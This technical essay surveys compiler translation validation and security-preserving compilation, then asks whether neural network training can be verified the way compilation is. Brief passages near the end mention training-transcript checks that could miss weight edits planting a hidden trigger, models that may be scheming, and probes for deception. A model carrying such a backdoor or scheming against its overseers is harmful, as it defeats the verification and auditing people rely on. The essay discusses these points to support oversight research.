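The validator replaces each variable with its definition and stores the result as a value graph, in which identical expressions share a node. It then applies rewrite rules that turn 3 + 3 into 6 and z + z into `z << 1`, which doubles z by shifting its bits one place to the left. The results of both programs become `(a · 6) << 1` and share a node, so they are equal.

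Reads and writes fit into the same scheme if each takes the state of memory as an extra input and each write produces a new state. In a loop, one kind of node represents the sequence of values that a variable takes, and another picks out its value when the loop exits. Simplifying the graph may then remove the loop entirely. In a longer example, a loop repeatedly chooses between two memory locations, and the program then writes 42 to the chosen one. Applying the rewrite rules shows that the choice is always the same and cannot affect the returned value, which reduces to m << 1.

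Tristan and colleagues ran seven LLVM optimizations in a row on SQLite and 11 other programs, including GCC. Their validator compared only the first and last versions of each function, and it accepted 80% of the optimized functions. It did best on SQLite, at nearly 90%, but they had developed its rules on that program.

Many rejections came from missing rules. For example, LLVM can compute a string's length once before a loop if the loop does not change the string, but the validator had no rule for `strlen`, the C function that computes the length. It also lacked rules for floating-point arithmetic. Each new optimization may need new rules. Even when the validator accepts a translation, it guarantees nothing about runs that never end or that cause an error.

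The order of the rules matters too. Suppose a graph contains (x + x) − x. If the validator first rewrites x + x as x << 1, a rule that simplifies (y + z) − z to y no longer applies. Equality saturation avoids this problem by keeping both forms and recording that they are equal. It keeps adding equal forms until the rules produce nothing new or it reaches a limit. An earlier validator for Java bytecode used this method. Tristan and colleagues chose one-way rules because they expected them to scale better to large functions, and they picked the directions that LLVM usually uses.

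### A test on four compilers

In *Black-box equivalence checking across compiler optimizations* (2017), Dahiya and Bansal measured how well simulation relations work without help from the compiler. They compiled C programs without optimization and again at levels O2 and O3, using GCC, Clang (based on LLVM), Intel's compiler and CompCert. Most of the programs came from SPEC, a standard set of benchmarks for computer speed. Their checker compared each function's unoptimized and optimized machine code, covering all the optimizations at once.

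The checker searches for matching paths through the two functions. At each pair of matched points, it generates many candidate equations and inequalities relating the two functions' values. It discards those that a solver cannot prove and repeats until the remaining ones can be proved by assuming one another. If they don't establish that the functions produce the same result, it tries a different match.

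Across 26,007 pairs of functions, the checker proved 76% equivalent at O2 and 72% at O3, or 74% overall. Most of the failures were timeouts after five hours. The checker did much better on smaller functions, succeeding on 97% of those with up to 105 lines of assembly code and 90% of those with up to 345. Half of the successful proofs took less than 8.5 seconds.

The checker does not support interchange or tiling, but Dahiya and Bansal note that most compiler transformations can be matched step by step. So for ordinary C programs, the main obstacle was the computation needed to find and check a relation for a large function. The figure might have been lower had Dahiya and Bansal not switched off inlining and some optimizations that exploit undefined behavior. They also left out the 4% of functions that contained unsupported instructions, mostly floating-point ones.

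One function in the study adds the positive elements of an array g to a variable `sum`. When n is positive, GCC turns the loop on the left into the one on the right:

```
                                r = sum;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)         for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
  if (g[i] > 0)                   r = r + (g[i] > 0 ? g[i] : 0);
    sum = sum + g[i];           sum = r;
```

The target keeps the total in a register r and writes it to memory once. This is correct only if no g[i] occupies the same memory as `sum`. As in Necula's array example, the compiler may assume this because going past the end of the array is undefined behavior. A validator that does not make the same assumption will reject the target. Dahiya and Bansal measured the effect of such assumptions on four programs and found that they raised the success rate by 15% to 52%.

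### When optimizers disagree about the language

The meaning of LLVM's `select` instruction was unsettled, and so was that of a branch whose condition is poison. Two optimizations of LLVM's intermediate language relied on conflicting rules for such a branch.

The first, called loop unswitching, moves a test out of a loop:

```
while (c) { if (d) p(); else q(); }
```

```
if (d) { while (c) p(); } else { while (c) q(); }
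```

If c is false from the start, the source never tests d, but the target does. If d is poison and branching on poison is undefined behavior, the target has undefined behavior that the source lacks, so the optimization is wrong. The optimization is correct if branching on poison just takes one of the two branches.

The other optimization relies on the equality test to replace `if (x == y) use(x)` with `if (x == y) use(y)`. This is correct only if branching on poison is undefined behavior. Suppose x is 3 and y is poison. If branching on poison instead takes either side, the source may call `use(3)` while the target calls `use` with poison.

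No single rule makes both optimizations correct. While the language's documentation leaves the question open, the specification is at fault, and a proof that assumes either rule is valid only under that rule. Once LLVM's developers choose a rule, the optimization that breaks it is at fault. They chose to make branching on poison undefined behavior, so loop unswitching now has to "freeze" d before branching on it, which replaces poison with an arbitrary but ordinary value.

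Dahiya and Bansal encountered a similar problem outside LLVM. They found two apparent bugs in Intel's compiler, one of which stemmed from confusion about what a compiler option was supposed to mean.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits. The common double-precision format has 53 binary digits. Just above 2⁵³, which is about 9 × 10¹⁵, it can represent only even whole numbers. The exact value of 10¹⁶ + 1 is therefore unavailable, and the computer rounds it to 10¹⁶. As a result:

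(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Vectorization can cause the same discrepancy. A loop that adds 10¹⁶, 1, −10¹⁶ and 1 in order returns 1. A vectorized version that keeps one running total for the first and third numbers and another for the second and fourth gets totals of 0 and 2, and returns 2. The target does not refine the source, even though 2 is the exact sum.

Which part is at fault depends on what the programmer has asked for. Under the usual rules of C, the order of the additions is part of the program's meaning, so the optimization is wrong. With an option such as GCC's `-ffast-math`, the programmer allows the compiler to regroup sums. The source then has several legal results, as `f() + g()` does, and the vectorized program may refine it. But any proof about the source must then hold for every grouping, which is much harder to prove. Allowing a small error instead would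 not cover this example, because one answer is double the other.

A proof method that uses the wrong arithmetic can accept an incorrect optimization. Goldberg's formulas for the pipelining example treat array elements as exact real numbers. This is harmless for pipelining, which doesn't change the individual additions, but a validator with the same formulas would accept a regrouped sum even though regrouping can change a floating-point result. Bernstein's conditions help here because they are strict enough to forbid reordering two additions to the same total. Li and colleagues' validator therefore accepts Pluto's new schedule only because each total still receives its products in the original order.

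### When another thread is watching

Programs often run several threads at once on shared memory, so one thread can read what another has written partway through a loop. The permutation rule and value graphs, however, compare only results.

GCC's version of the `sum` loop is correct in a single-threaded program, but it can lose an update if a second thread writes to `sum`. Suppose no element of g is positive and `sum` is 5. While the loop runs, a second thread sets `sum` to 6. The source loop never accesses `sum`, so the final value is 6. The target copies 5 into r before the loop and writes it back afterward, which erases the second thread's update.

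Dahiya and Bansal state that their definition of equivalence does not cover concurrency, so their proof is valid for a single thread. But since 2011 the C standard has generally prohibited compilers from adding a write to shared memory that the source would not make, so the optimization is incorrect for a program with several threads.

Reordering can also go wrong without adding a write. One thread prepares a message and then announces it:

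```
data = 42;
ready = 1;
```

Another thread waits until `ready` is 1 and then reads `data`. The two assignments use different locations, so Bernstein's conditions allow a compiler to swap them. The second thread may then read `ready` as 1 while `data` still holds its old value.

If `ready` is an ordinary variable, the program is at fault. C treats unsynchronized access to a variable by multiple threads as undefined behavior if at least one of them writes to it, so the compiler may swap the assignments. A programmer who needs the order preserved must declare `ready` as atomic, which by default makes the swap illegal. A validator that checked only which locations the assignments use would still accept the swap, which would be a fault in the proof method. Keeping the instructions in order may not be enough, because on ARM processors other threads can see two ordinary writes in the opposite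 order unless the compiler uses special instructions to prevent it.

The C specification has a gap for relaxed atomics, the weakest kind. Suppose x and y both start at 0, and one thread copies x to y while another copies y to x. The formal rules of the 2011 standard do not exclude a run in which both threads read 42, each reading the value the other wrote. No compiler or processor is known to produce this result, and the standard informally recommends that implementations prevent it. Turning that recommendation into a precise rule is difficult because the rule must still allow the reorderings that compilers and processors perform. Until C has such a rule, anyone writing a refinement proof for programs that use relaxed atomics must first choose a definition of what the source program is allowed to do.

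## Security properties that a correct compiler can destroy

A compiler can satisfy its correctness theorem and still remove a protection that the programmer wrote into the source. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) traces the problem to proofs that model the state of the program but not the state of the machine that runs it.

### A key that stays in memory

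This function erases a secret key before it returns:

```
crypt() {
  key = read_key();
  ...                // work with the key
  key = 0;           // erase it
}
```

Nothing reads `key` after the last line, so that assignment is a "dead store", and GCC removes it whenever optimization is on. The removal is easy to prove correct because the two programs need to agree only on live variables, and `key` is no longer live. They make the same calls and return the same result. But in the target program the key stays in memory, where an attacker may find it through a bug elsewhere in the application. The formal definition of C treats a function's local variables as gone once the function returns, but on a real machine their bytes remain until something overwrites them.

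Other correct optimizations cause similar trouble. A compiler may turn the first of these lines into the second if `priv` is usually true:

```
secret = 0; if (priv)  secret = K;
secret = K; if (!priv) secret = 0;
```

The final values are the same, but the second version briefly puts K in memory even when the program lacks the privilege to use it.

Programmers can protect a write that erases data by marking the variable as volatile, but D'Silva and colleagues point out that developers often misuse volatile and that compilers have mistranslated it. People also dispute who is at fault. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that compiler developers expect users to know the language's rules, while users may wrongly assume that their code is secure.

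Checking each compilation for such leaks is harder than checking it for correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that a validator can check the removal of dead stores for correctness in polynomial time, but deciding whether the removal has added a leak is undecidable in general. Even for programs with finitely many states, it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They therefore changed the optimization itself so that it removes a store only if a quick, cautious analysis shows that this adds no leak, and they proved the new version secure.

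### A branch in constant-time code

Attackers can recover cryptographic keys by measuring how long a program takes. Suppose a function returns x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. With an ordinary `if`, the processor runs different instructions in the two cases, which can affect the running time. Cryptographers avoid the branch:

```
mask = 0 - bit;
return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

With unsigned integers, the mask is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. The `&` operation gives a 1 only in positions where both inputs have a 1. If x = 1100 and y = 1010 in four-digit binary, the same instructions produce x (1100) when the mask is 1111 and y (1010) when it is 0000.

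Code is "constant-time" if neither its branches nor the memory addresses it uses depend on secrets. Its running time may still depend on public inputs, such as the length of a message.

A compiler can recognize the masking pattern and replace it with a branch. The result is the same for all inputs, so the target refines the source. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes in eight cryptographic libraries compiled with many versions of GCC and LLVM for six processor architectures. In each of 44,604 experiments, they ran one algorithm from one compiled library several times in an emulator, changing only the secret key. If the branches or memory addresses differed between runs, they depended on the key.

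They found compiler-made leaks on every architecture and at every optimization level, even in source code that its developers had formally verified to be free of them. Only some of these leaks are useful to an attacker. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack on the reference implementation of ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. The attack worked because Clang had undone the programmers' protection.

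The x86 processors that CompCert targeted have no instruction for converting an unsigned 32-bit integer to floating point. *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) explains that CompCert 3.4 used the signed conversion and added a branch for values of 2³¹ or more. If the integer was secret, the branch leaked its top bit. CompCert's proof was valid, but the events it compared did not include branches.

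### What refinement carries over

A trace property is a condition that each run of a program meets or fails on its own, such as "the program never writes to the network after reading a file". If the source program satisfies a trace property, so does every target program that refines it.

Some requirements concern the whole set of a system's possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider call these hyperproperties, and their paper *Hyperproperties* (2009) gives the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit h, choosing freely among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so it meets the policy that possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A system that always outputs h refines the first system, which already allowed each of its runs. But its output reveals h, because the refinement removed the runs that hid it.

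Some hyperproperties do survive refinement. One is the rule that any two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same outputs. Every pair of target runs is also a pair of source runs, so removing runs cannot create a pair that breaks the rule. The same holds for every hyperproperty that remains true when runs are removed. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) extended this classic result to compilers whose source and target have different kinds of traces.

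A correct compiler can break the rule "the timing does not depend on the secret" because the traces contain no timing, so the compiler's theorem does not cover it. This rule is also about pairs of runs, so removing runs does not break it. The theorem does not cover "no key remains in memory" either, even though that is a condition on a single run, because the traces do not record what is left in memory.

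### Adding leakage to the trace

Barthe and colleagues repaired CompCert by adding leakage to its traces. Each branch now produces an event with the truth value of its condition, and each memory access or function call produces one with the address. A program is constant-time if any two runs that differ only in their secrets produce the same leakage.

The source and target need not leak the same things, because an optimizer has good reasons to remove branches and memory accesses. The theorem requires only that the compiler preserve the absence of secrets in the leakage:

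If S is safe and constant-time, and the compiler translates S into T, then T is constant-time.

A normal simulation proof matches one run of the source with one run of the target, so each step forms a square. The new property compares two runs of each program, so the square becomes a cube whose front and back faces show the same step with different secrets. If the two source steps leak the same information, the proof must show that the two target steps also leak the same information as each other.

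The masking example shows how the cube can fail even when both squares hold. The source has no branch, so it leaks nothing whether the secret bit is 1 or 0. After the compiler adds a branch, the target leaks "true" in one run and "false" in the other, although both runs still return the right number.

The team first replaced the branches that CompCert introduced with conditional moves, which choose between two values without branching. They then proved preservation for 17 passes, and only one needed a direct proof with the cube:

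| Effect on leakage | Passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Building the RTL graph |
| Some events disappear | 5 | Reusing earlier results |
| Addresses change with the memory layout | 2 | Laying out the memory for function calls |
| Another change that the proof can predict without the secrets | 3 | Inlining |
| Proved directly with the cube | 1 | Arranging the graph as a list of instructions |

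For the first group, the old proofs needed only minimal changes. When events disappear, the proof must also show that secrets do not influence which events disappear. The last pass may turn `if (c) a else b` into `if (!c) b else a`. This reverses the truth value that the branch leaks, but it does so in both runs, so leaks that matched before still match.

The work took half a person-year and made the formal development 14% larger. Cryptographic test programs ran 1.45% slower on average. The new theorem starts from a deterministic subset of C, leaves out two compiler passes and does not cover `switch` statements. It also assumes that an instruction's running time does not depend on the values of its operands, which is not true of division on some processors.

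Preserving constant time does not guarantee that a key is erased. Deleting `key = 0` removes a memory access in every run, whatever the key is, so the optimization preserves constant time. Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code, addresses erasure separately. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes an extension of the Jasmin compiler that overwrites the stack, the memory that holds local variables, before a sensitive function returns. The protection then holds even against an attacker who can read the stack when the function returns.

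One can also check the compiled program directly, as the tool chain in *FreeSBee* (2026) does. This catches leaks from any compiler, but Arranz Olmos and colleagues note that the results are harder for programmers to use because they refer to machine code.

### Speculative execution

Modern processors predict which way a branch will go and start executing the instructions that follow. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. Spectre attacks, which became public in 2018, train the processor to predict wrongly and then read those traces. Constant-time code can be vulnerable to them because the definition of constant time covers only the instructions that the program is supposed to run.

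Van der Wall and Meyer (2024), in *SNIP*, found that register allocation can create such a vulnerability. In this simplified version of their example, the compiler has run out of registers and added the first and third lines to keep the public value `bytes` in memory during the loop:

```
slot = bytes;
for (i = 0; i < 8; i++) buf[i] = sec[i];
bytes = slot;
if (bytes < 64) { ... }
```

The array `buf` has eight elements, and `slot` comes right after it in memory. In a normal run, the loop copies eight secret values and the program never branches on them. But if the processor wrongly predicts a ninth iteration, it writes the next secret value into `slot`. It then loads that value into `bytes` and branches on it, which reveals whether the secret is below 64. Van der Wall and Meyer think this particular attack would be hard to carry out on real hardware, but they confirmed the weakness in a mainstream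 compiler's output for code from libsodium, a widely used cryptographic library. They also developed an automatic fix and proved it correct.

Optimizers can also delete protections against Spectre. One technique keeps a flag that is 0 in normal execution and all ones after the processor guesses a branch wrong. The program combines this flag with each loaded value, so a wrong guess replaces the value with ones. Arranz Olmos and colleagues found that GCC removes this code at its lowest optimization level because it has no effect in normal execution. Turning optimization off does not reliably fix this, because GCC then keeps more values in memory, which introduced a leak in another of their examples. Jasmin's compiler also introduced a leak by reusing one array's memory for another.

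A proof about speculative execution must account for the attacker's influence over the processor's guesses. A program is speculative constant-time if two runs that differ only in their secrets leak the same information whenever the attacker makes the same choices. Compilation changes the branches and memory accesses that an attacker can exploit, so van der Wall and Meyer's simulation also translates each attack on the compiled program into a matching attack on the source program.

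Arranz Olmos and colleagues proved that nine passes modeled on Jasmin's preserve the property in a small experimental compiler. They also tightened the checker that Jasmin programmers use, and adapted every program in a library of Jasmin cryptography without slowing it down. A full result is still missing, and *dfence* (2026) describes proofs of this kind for compilers such as Jasmin's as an active research topic. *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025) takes another approach, rewriting a program to make speculation part of its ordinary execution, so existing methods for constant-time code can handle it.

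### Linking with hostile code

The theorems so far cover whole programs, but most programs use libraries written by other people. Suppose a C module keeps a PIN in a private variable. Other C code has no legitimate way to read it, but a malicious library in machine code can search memory for it. Compiling the module correctly does not prevent this.

Secure compilation requires that hostile code can do no more to the compiled program than source code could do to the original. In a basic version defined by Thibault and colleagues, P is part of a program, A is hostile machine code, and m is a finite record of what happens when the compiled P runs with A. For every such m, some source code A′ must produce the same record when it runs with P. So if no source code can make P do something forbidden, no machine code can make the compiled P do it.

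Proving this requires constructing A′ from the record. For a single record, A′ can count the events and perform the next one each time it gets control. This is enough to preserve rules that forbid a bad event in a single run. Secrecy requires comparing runs, so the same A′ must reproduce several records, for instance from runs with different secrets. A counter no longer works, because A′ must determine which record to reproduce from the calls and return values it receives. The chain of small passes that Thibault and colleagues built solves this problem for a simple language. Researchers have proved the single-record version for a compiler based on CompCert, but not yet the version that secrecy needs.

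### Choosing what to observe

D'Silva and colleagues define equivalence relative to what an observer can see. One of their examples compares `x = 5; y = x + 1` with `x = 3; y = x + 3`. The programs look the same to an observer who sees only the final value of y, which is 6 in both, or who only counts the statements, but an observer who sees the value of x can tell them apart.

A simulation proof covers only the program behavior recorded in its trace. Recording more makes the theorem stronger but restricts the optimizer. Constant-time compilers therefore record branches and memory addresses as a substitute for exact running time. Spectre attacks exploited speculative execution, which those traces left out.

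## Can training be treated as compilation?

Training and compilation have a similar outline. People supply something they can inspect, an automatic process optimizes it, and the result is efficient but hard to read. If the resemblance goes deep enough, a validator could certify a trained network as it certifies compiled code, and nobody would have to understand the weights. That argument has five premises:

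1. **Source.** There is a source with a definite meaning.
2. **Observation.** Whatever people care about shows up in the behavior that the proof compares.
3. **Relation.** States of the source correspond to states of the network.
4. **Composition.** Matches between single steps add up to a match between whole runs.
5. **Cost.** Checking the match is cheaper than redoing the work.

If all five hold, the network refines its source, and proofs about the source carry over to the network.

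Even compilers do not always meet these premises. The meaning of LLVM's `select` was unsettled, and CompCert's traces left out branches. Loop interchange left no simple relation between the original and transformed programs, and Dahiya and Bansal's checker ran out of time on large functions.

For a network, the premise about observation requires defining the behavior in question in terms of inputs and outputs. "The network never returns a negative number" already does this, but "the network never helps a criminal" first needs a definition of "helps". The premise about relations requires an abstraction map, which is a function from the network's activations to the variables of the source. The map must be right for every input the claim covers, because the proof of each step assumes that the relation held at the step before.

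Composition is harder for networks than for compilers because the matches are usually approximate. If each layer can double the error it receives, an error of 0.001 can grow to more than 16 after 14 layers. A test of the composition premise must therefore establish a usefully small limit on the final error. The premise that checking takes a practical amount of computation fails if the only way to check a network is to run it on every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten fragments.

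All of this presupposes a source.

### Examples and a loss

The obvious candidate is the training examples together with the loss, since engineers choose both. But these do not determine what the network does with a new input. Suppose the examples give the absolute values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Two networks fit them perfectly:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 2)

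The extra term in g is 0 for every x up to 2, so both networks have a loss of zero. For x = 100, f returns 100 and g returns −96. A separate test set reveals the difference only if it includes inputs above 2. Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, point out that two networks can behave differently even while their losses on training and test data converge.

One reply is that a source program may leave choices open, as C does with the evaluation order of `f() + g()` and the behavior of signed overflow. The training examples could be an underspecified source of this kind, which requires the right answer for five inputs and allows any output for the rest. Both networks would then refine it.

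This reply preserves the definition but loses the guarantee, because only what is true of every allowed behavior carries over to the target, and here that is just the list of examples. The validator would only run the network on its training data. A C programmer can avoid undefined behavior by writing a safe program, but people train networks to use them on new inputs. Large training sets also contain mistakes and contradictions, so a network may not be able to fit every example. The requirement then has to be an average, and a network that is right on 99.9% of a million examples still gets a thousand wrong.

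Translation validation is meant to make it unnecessary to trust the compiler, which in this analogy is the optimizer. It may well be true that training rarely produces functions like g because it tends to find simpler ones, but relying on this means trusting the optimizer.

### A description in English

*Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) presents a system that lets a developer describe a function in English, such as one that sorts email by urgency. Large language models generate example inputs and outputs that fit the description, and the system trains on them to specialize a small model with 0.6 billion weights. After about a minute, the developer has a reusable function that runs without the large models.

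Deng and colleagues tested the system on tasks for which an earlier, faster method had never exactly matched the reference answer. The trained functions were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the earlier method. Because several outputs can satisfy the same description, the researchers used another language model, GPT-5.5, to grade the answers.

The description is readable, but it has no definite meaning in the compiler's sense. "Signature needed by EOD" is clearly urgent, but the description may not be precise enough to determine whether an invitation to lunch is urgent. A judge can estimate how often the function is right, but proving refinement requires an exact set of allowed behaviors, which the description doesn't provide. Deng and colleagues advise anyone who needs guaranteed correctness to validate the outputs or keep ordinary code in control.

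### Programs compiled into weights

A network built by a compiler has a source program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that produces transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text. Attention layers move information between positions, and layers called MLPs work on each position separately. Every layer adds its results to the lists. Tracr's source language, RASP, has one kind of operation for attention layers and another for MLPs.

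One RASP program computes what fraction of the letters so far are x. It first sets `is_x` to 1 at each x and to 0 elsewhere. Then, at each position, it averages `is_x` over that position and all earlier ones. For the input "xacx", it gives:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps. It draws a graph of the operations, works out which values each variable can take, and turns each operation into a piece of network. Here `is_x` becomes an MLP and the average becomes an attention layer. Tracr then assigns the pieces to layers, joins them into one model and fills in the weights. The finished network has 14 numbers per position, of which 12 encode the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the fraction. The compiler therefore supplies the simulation relation, which matches `is_x` to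 a particular number in the network after the first MLP.

Tracr approximates some numerical functions with straight-line pieces, so the compiled network does not always match its program exactly. Somebody also has to write the program first, and Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way. They built Tracr to test interpretability methods, which try to explain what happens inside a network, on networks whose workings are already known.

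Further training can break the match between a compiled network and its source program. Compiled networks use more space than they need because they store each variable separately, so Lindner and colleagues trained a compression step that shortens each list of numbers. The training rewarded matching both the original network's final output and the output of each of its layers. For the letter-counting program, 6 numbers per position worked as well as 14.

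Another program sorts a list by counting how many items are smaller than each item, which gives the item's new position. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The original network represented each new position as a row of zeros with a single 1, while the compressed network seemed to use one number instead.

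Compilers also change representations, as when the optimized 4·i loop replaced i with t. The sorting program can still serve as a source for the compressed network, but someone has to find and check a new relation because the one from Tracr no longer holds. A network that works "almost perfectly" also does not refine the program unless the claim excludes the inputs on which the network fails.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover RASP programs from the transformer weights that Tracr compiles them into. The model found the exact program in more than 30% of test cases and an equivalent one in more than 70%. However, it was tested only on Tracr's weights, which are more orderly than those of an ordinary trained network.

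### Mixing compiled and learned parts

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues proved a compiler correct for a much smaller class of networks. Their language, Cajal, works with true and false values and compiles to linear neurons, which multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. "True" becomes (1, 0), "false" becomes (0, 1), and a function becomes a table of weights. The expression `if c then a else b` becomes c₁ · a + c₂ · b, where c₁ and c₂ are the two numbers that represent c. If c is true, this is 1 · a + 0 · b, which equals a. *Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) extends the approach to programs with iteration.

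The theorem does not cover connections to learned parts. In one experiment, a network has to return a picture of a handwritten digit unchanged if it shows a 1, and otherwise turn it into a 1. The compiler supplies the `if`, and training supplies the part that recognizes a 1. That learned part can output (1.3, 4.7), which is neither true nor false, and the `if` then returns a mixture of both branches. Linking CompCert's output with code from another compiler creates a similar gap. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues ran experiments because nobody can predict exactly how such networks will learn, and found that networks with the compiled `if` learned faster.

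Leonhart (2026), in *Sutra*, writes a trained value back into a program's source code. Sutra is a programming language whose programs compile to neural networks. One of its programs sorts 24 words into three classes by comparing the numbers that represent each word with a prototype for each class. It multiplies each similarity score by a number w, which training raised from 1 to about 1.43. Leonhart put the value 1.431431 into the source code and recompiled it. The new network's scores differed from the trained network's by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

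This round trip produces a source program that closely reproduces a trained network's behavior, but most of what the network learned is not in the code. Training also adjusted the prototypes, which are long lists of numbers that the program receives as inputs. The network still classified every word correctly when Leonhart fixed w at 1 and trained only the prototypes, but its accuracy stayed at chance when she fixed the prototypes at random values and trained only w.

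Leonhart also acknowledges that the training experiments did not test new words, and that Sutra can store records inside other records but retrieves values perfectly only through two levels and no better than chance by eight. The round trip also differs importantly from compilation. A compiler's source exists before the target, so people can prove things about it in advance, but here training changes the source, and they have to redo any proof that depended on the old value of w.

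### A record of the training run

Training is a computation with a definite meaning. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a network's weights as the nearly deterministic result of the ordered training data and the run's settings, including the random seed. Hardware causes small differences between runs. The data, the settings and the weights saved during training make up a training transcript.

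A verifier can check a training transcript one segment at a time, much as a simulation proof covers a program's run step by step. The verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next saved set, and compares the result with the weights the developer reported. Because each check starts from reported weights, hardware differences do not build up across segments. But repeating every segment takes as much computation as the original training.

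*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that takes less computation than repeating the training. A model does unusually well on examples it has just trained on, so each saved set of weights should show this effect for the data the developer claims to have used. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The verifier can then repeat only the segments that look suspicious. The developer must also derive the random seed from the data set, which makes it much harder to invent a false history that leads to the same weights.

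In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, these methods exposed transcripts that joined two different runs or contained invented intermediate weights. They also detected data that a developer had secretly added or left out. They can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or small direct changes to the weights, which could plant a hidden response to some trigger. They do not apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data does not exist in advance.

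Developers could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an outsider that a computation followed certain rules, without revealing their data or weights. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way to produce such proofs for selected steps of a large training run (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). They estimate that it would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, and they list 13 open problems.

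Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only where the weights came from, not what the network does. Similarly, a proof that someone ran a particular version of GCC on a particular file would still be valid if a bug in GCC miscompiled the file. A network that learned something harmful from honestly reported data would pass every check, although knowing the data could help an auditor decide what to test.

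### What interpretability should deliver

Two candidates for a source remain. One is another version of the same network, whose weights define an output for every input even though nobody can read them. Checking that the two versions match can show that a change such as compression did no damage, but the new version will also have the old one's faults. The other is an algorithm that researchers extract from the trained network. People can reason about an algorithm, but someone still has to show that the network follows it.

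Researchers disagree about how much of the network the algorithm should explain. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for trying to understand networks completely. Gao wants researchers to find circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular behaviors, and to show that each circuit is necessary and sufficient for its behavior. This would make it easier to tell apart explanations that predict the same outputs, for example when a model may be scheming. Gao also expects deep understanding to remain useful for future models very different from current ones.

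Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. A circuit that researchers found in 2022 has more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, while circuits from networks that Gao's team trained to be easier to interpret need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for similarly complex behaviors. But in December 2025, Gao wrote that every existing technique scored zero on the strictest measures. One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible, because even a perfect answer to a single question requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it.

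Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress on concrete tasks and starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, and called for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. These methods don't need a source program to compare the model against. A probe that detects deception can be useful even if it sometimes fails, but it cannot prove that deception never occurs.

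Another possible aim is to prove that a claim holds for every input in a bounded domain, which is a declared and limited set of inputs. For example, one might prove that no input in the set makes the network produce a forbidden word, or that part of the network can never bypass a safety check on those inputs. If such an exact claim is false, a solver may be able to find a counterexample.

This aim does not require a single readable program for the whole network. Such a program may not exist in any useful form, because networks spread information across many activations and use the same activations for several purposes. The aim also does not require a proof that a language model will never produce harmful output. That proof would need a formal definition of "harmful" and a practical way to cover every input, and neither exists. Software engineers accept similar limits when they prove that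 one routine in a web browser never writes outside its own memory, even though they cannot prove that the browser will never crash.

The explanation also doesn't have to be unique. The formulas for f and g both describe the absolute value exactly on any domain that stops at 2, so a proof there could use either one.

Bounded claims are the closest of these aims to translation validation. CompCert's basic theorem applies only if the source program is safe, which the programmer must show. Similarly, a claim about a network on a bounded domain applies only to inputs in that domain, so something must keep other inputs out. Ordinary code can check whether a number lies between −2 and 2, but it cannot reliably check whether a message is a harmless question about cooking.

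## Comparing two versions of the same network

A refinement proof can use a trained network as its source and, as its target, the same network after engineers have made it faster or smaller, or divided it among many processors. Large networks go through several such changes before anyone uses them. Compilers make many of these changes, so translation validation applies almost directly.

### From tensor graph to processor

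A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes, such as a list (one axis) or a table (two axes). A tensor graph describes a network as operations on tensors, joined by arrows that show which results each operation uses. A compiler such as Google's XLA rewrites the graph into a more efficient one, fuses neighboring operations, and produces kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU or another specialized chip. If the network is too big for one chip, other software splits the graph across many chips and adds steps to exchange results between them.

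Tensor graphs are easier to compare than C programs in one way. They usually contain no cycles, so a run performs a fixed list of operations and then ends. The proof needs no loop invariant, and no measure to rule out infinite stuttering. But their size makes the comparison difficult. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 200,000 graphs from Google's data centers, and more than 40% had over 10,000 nodes, even with each fused group counted as one node.

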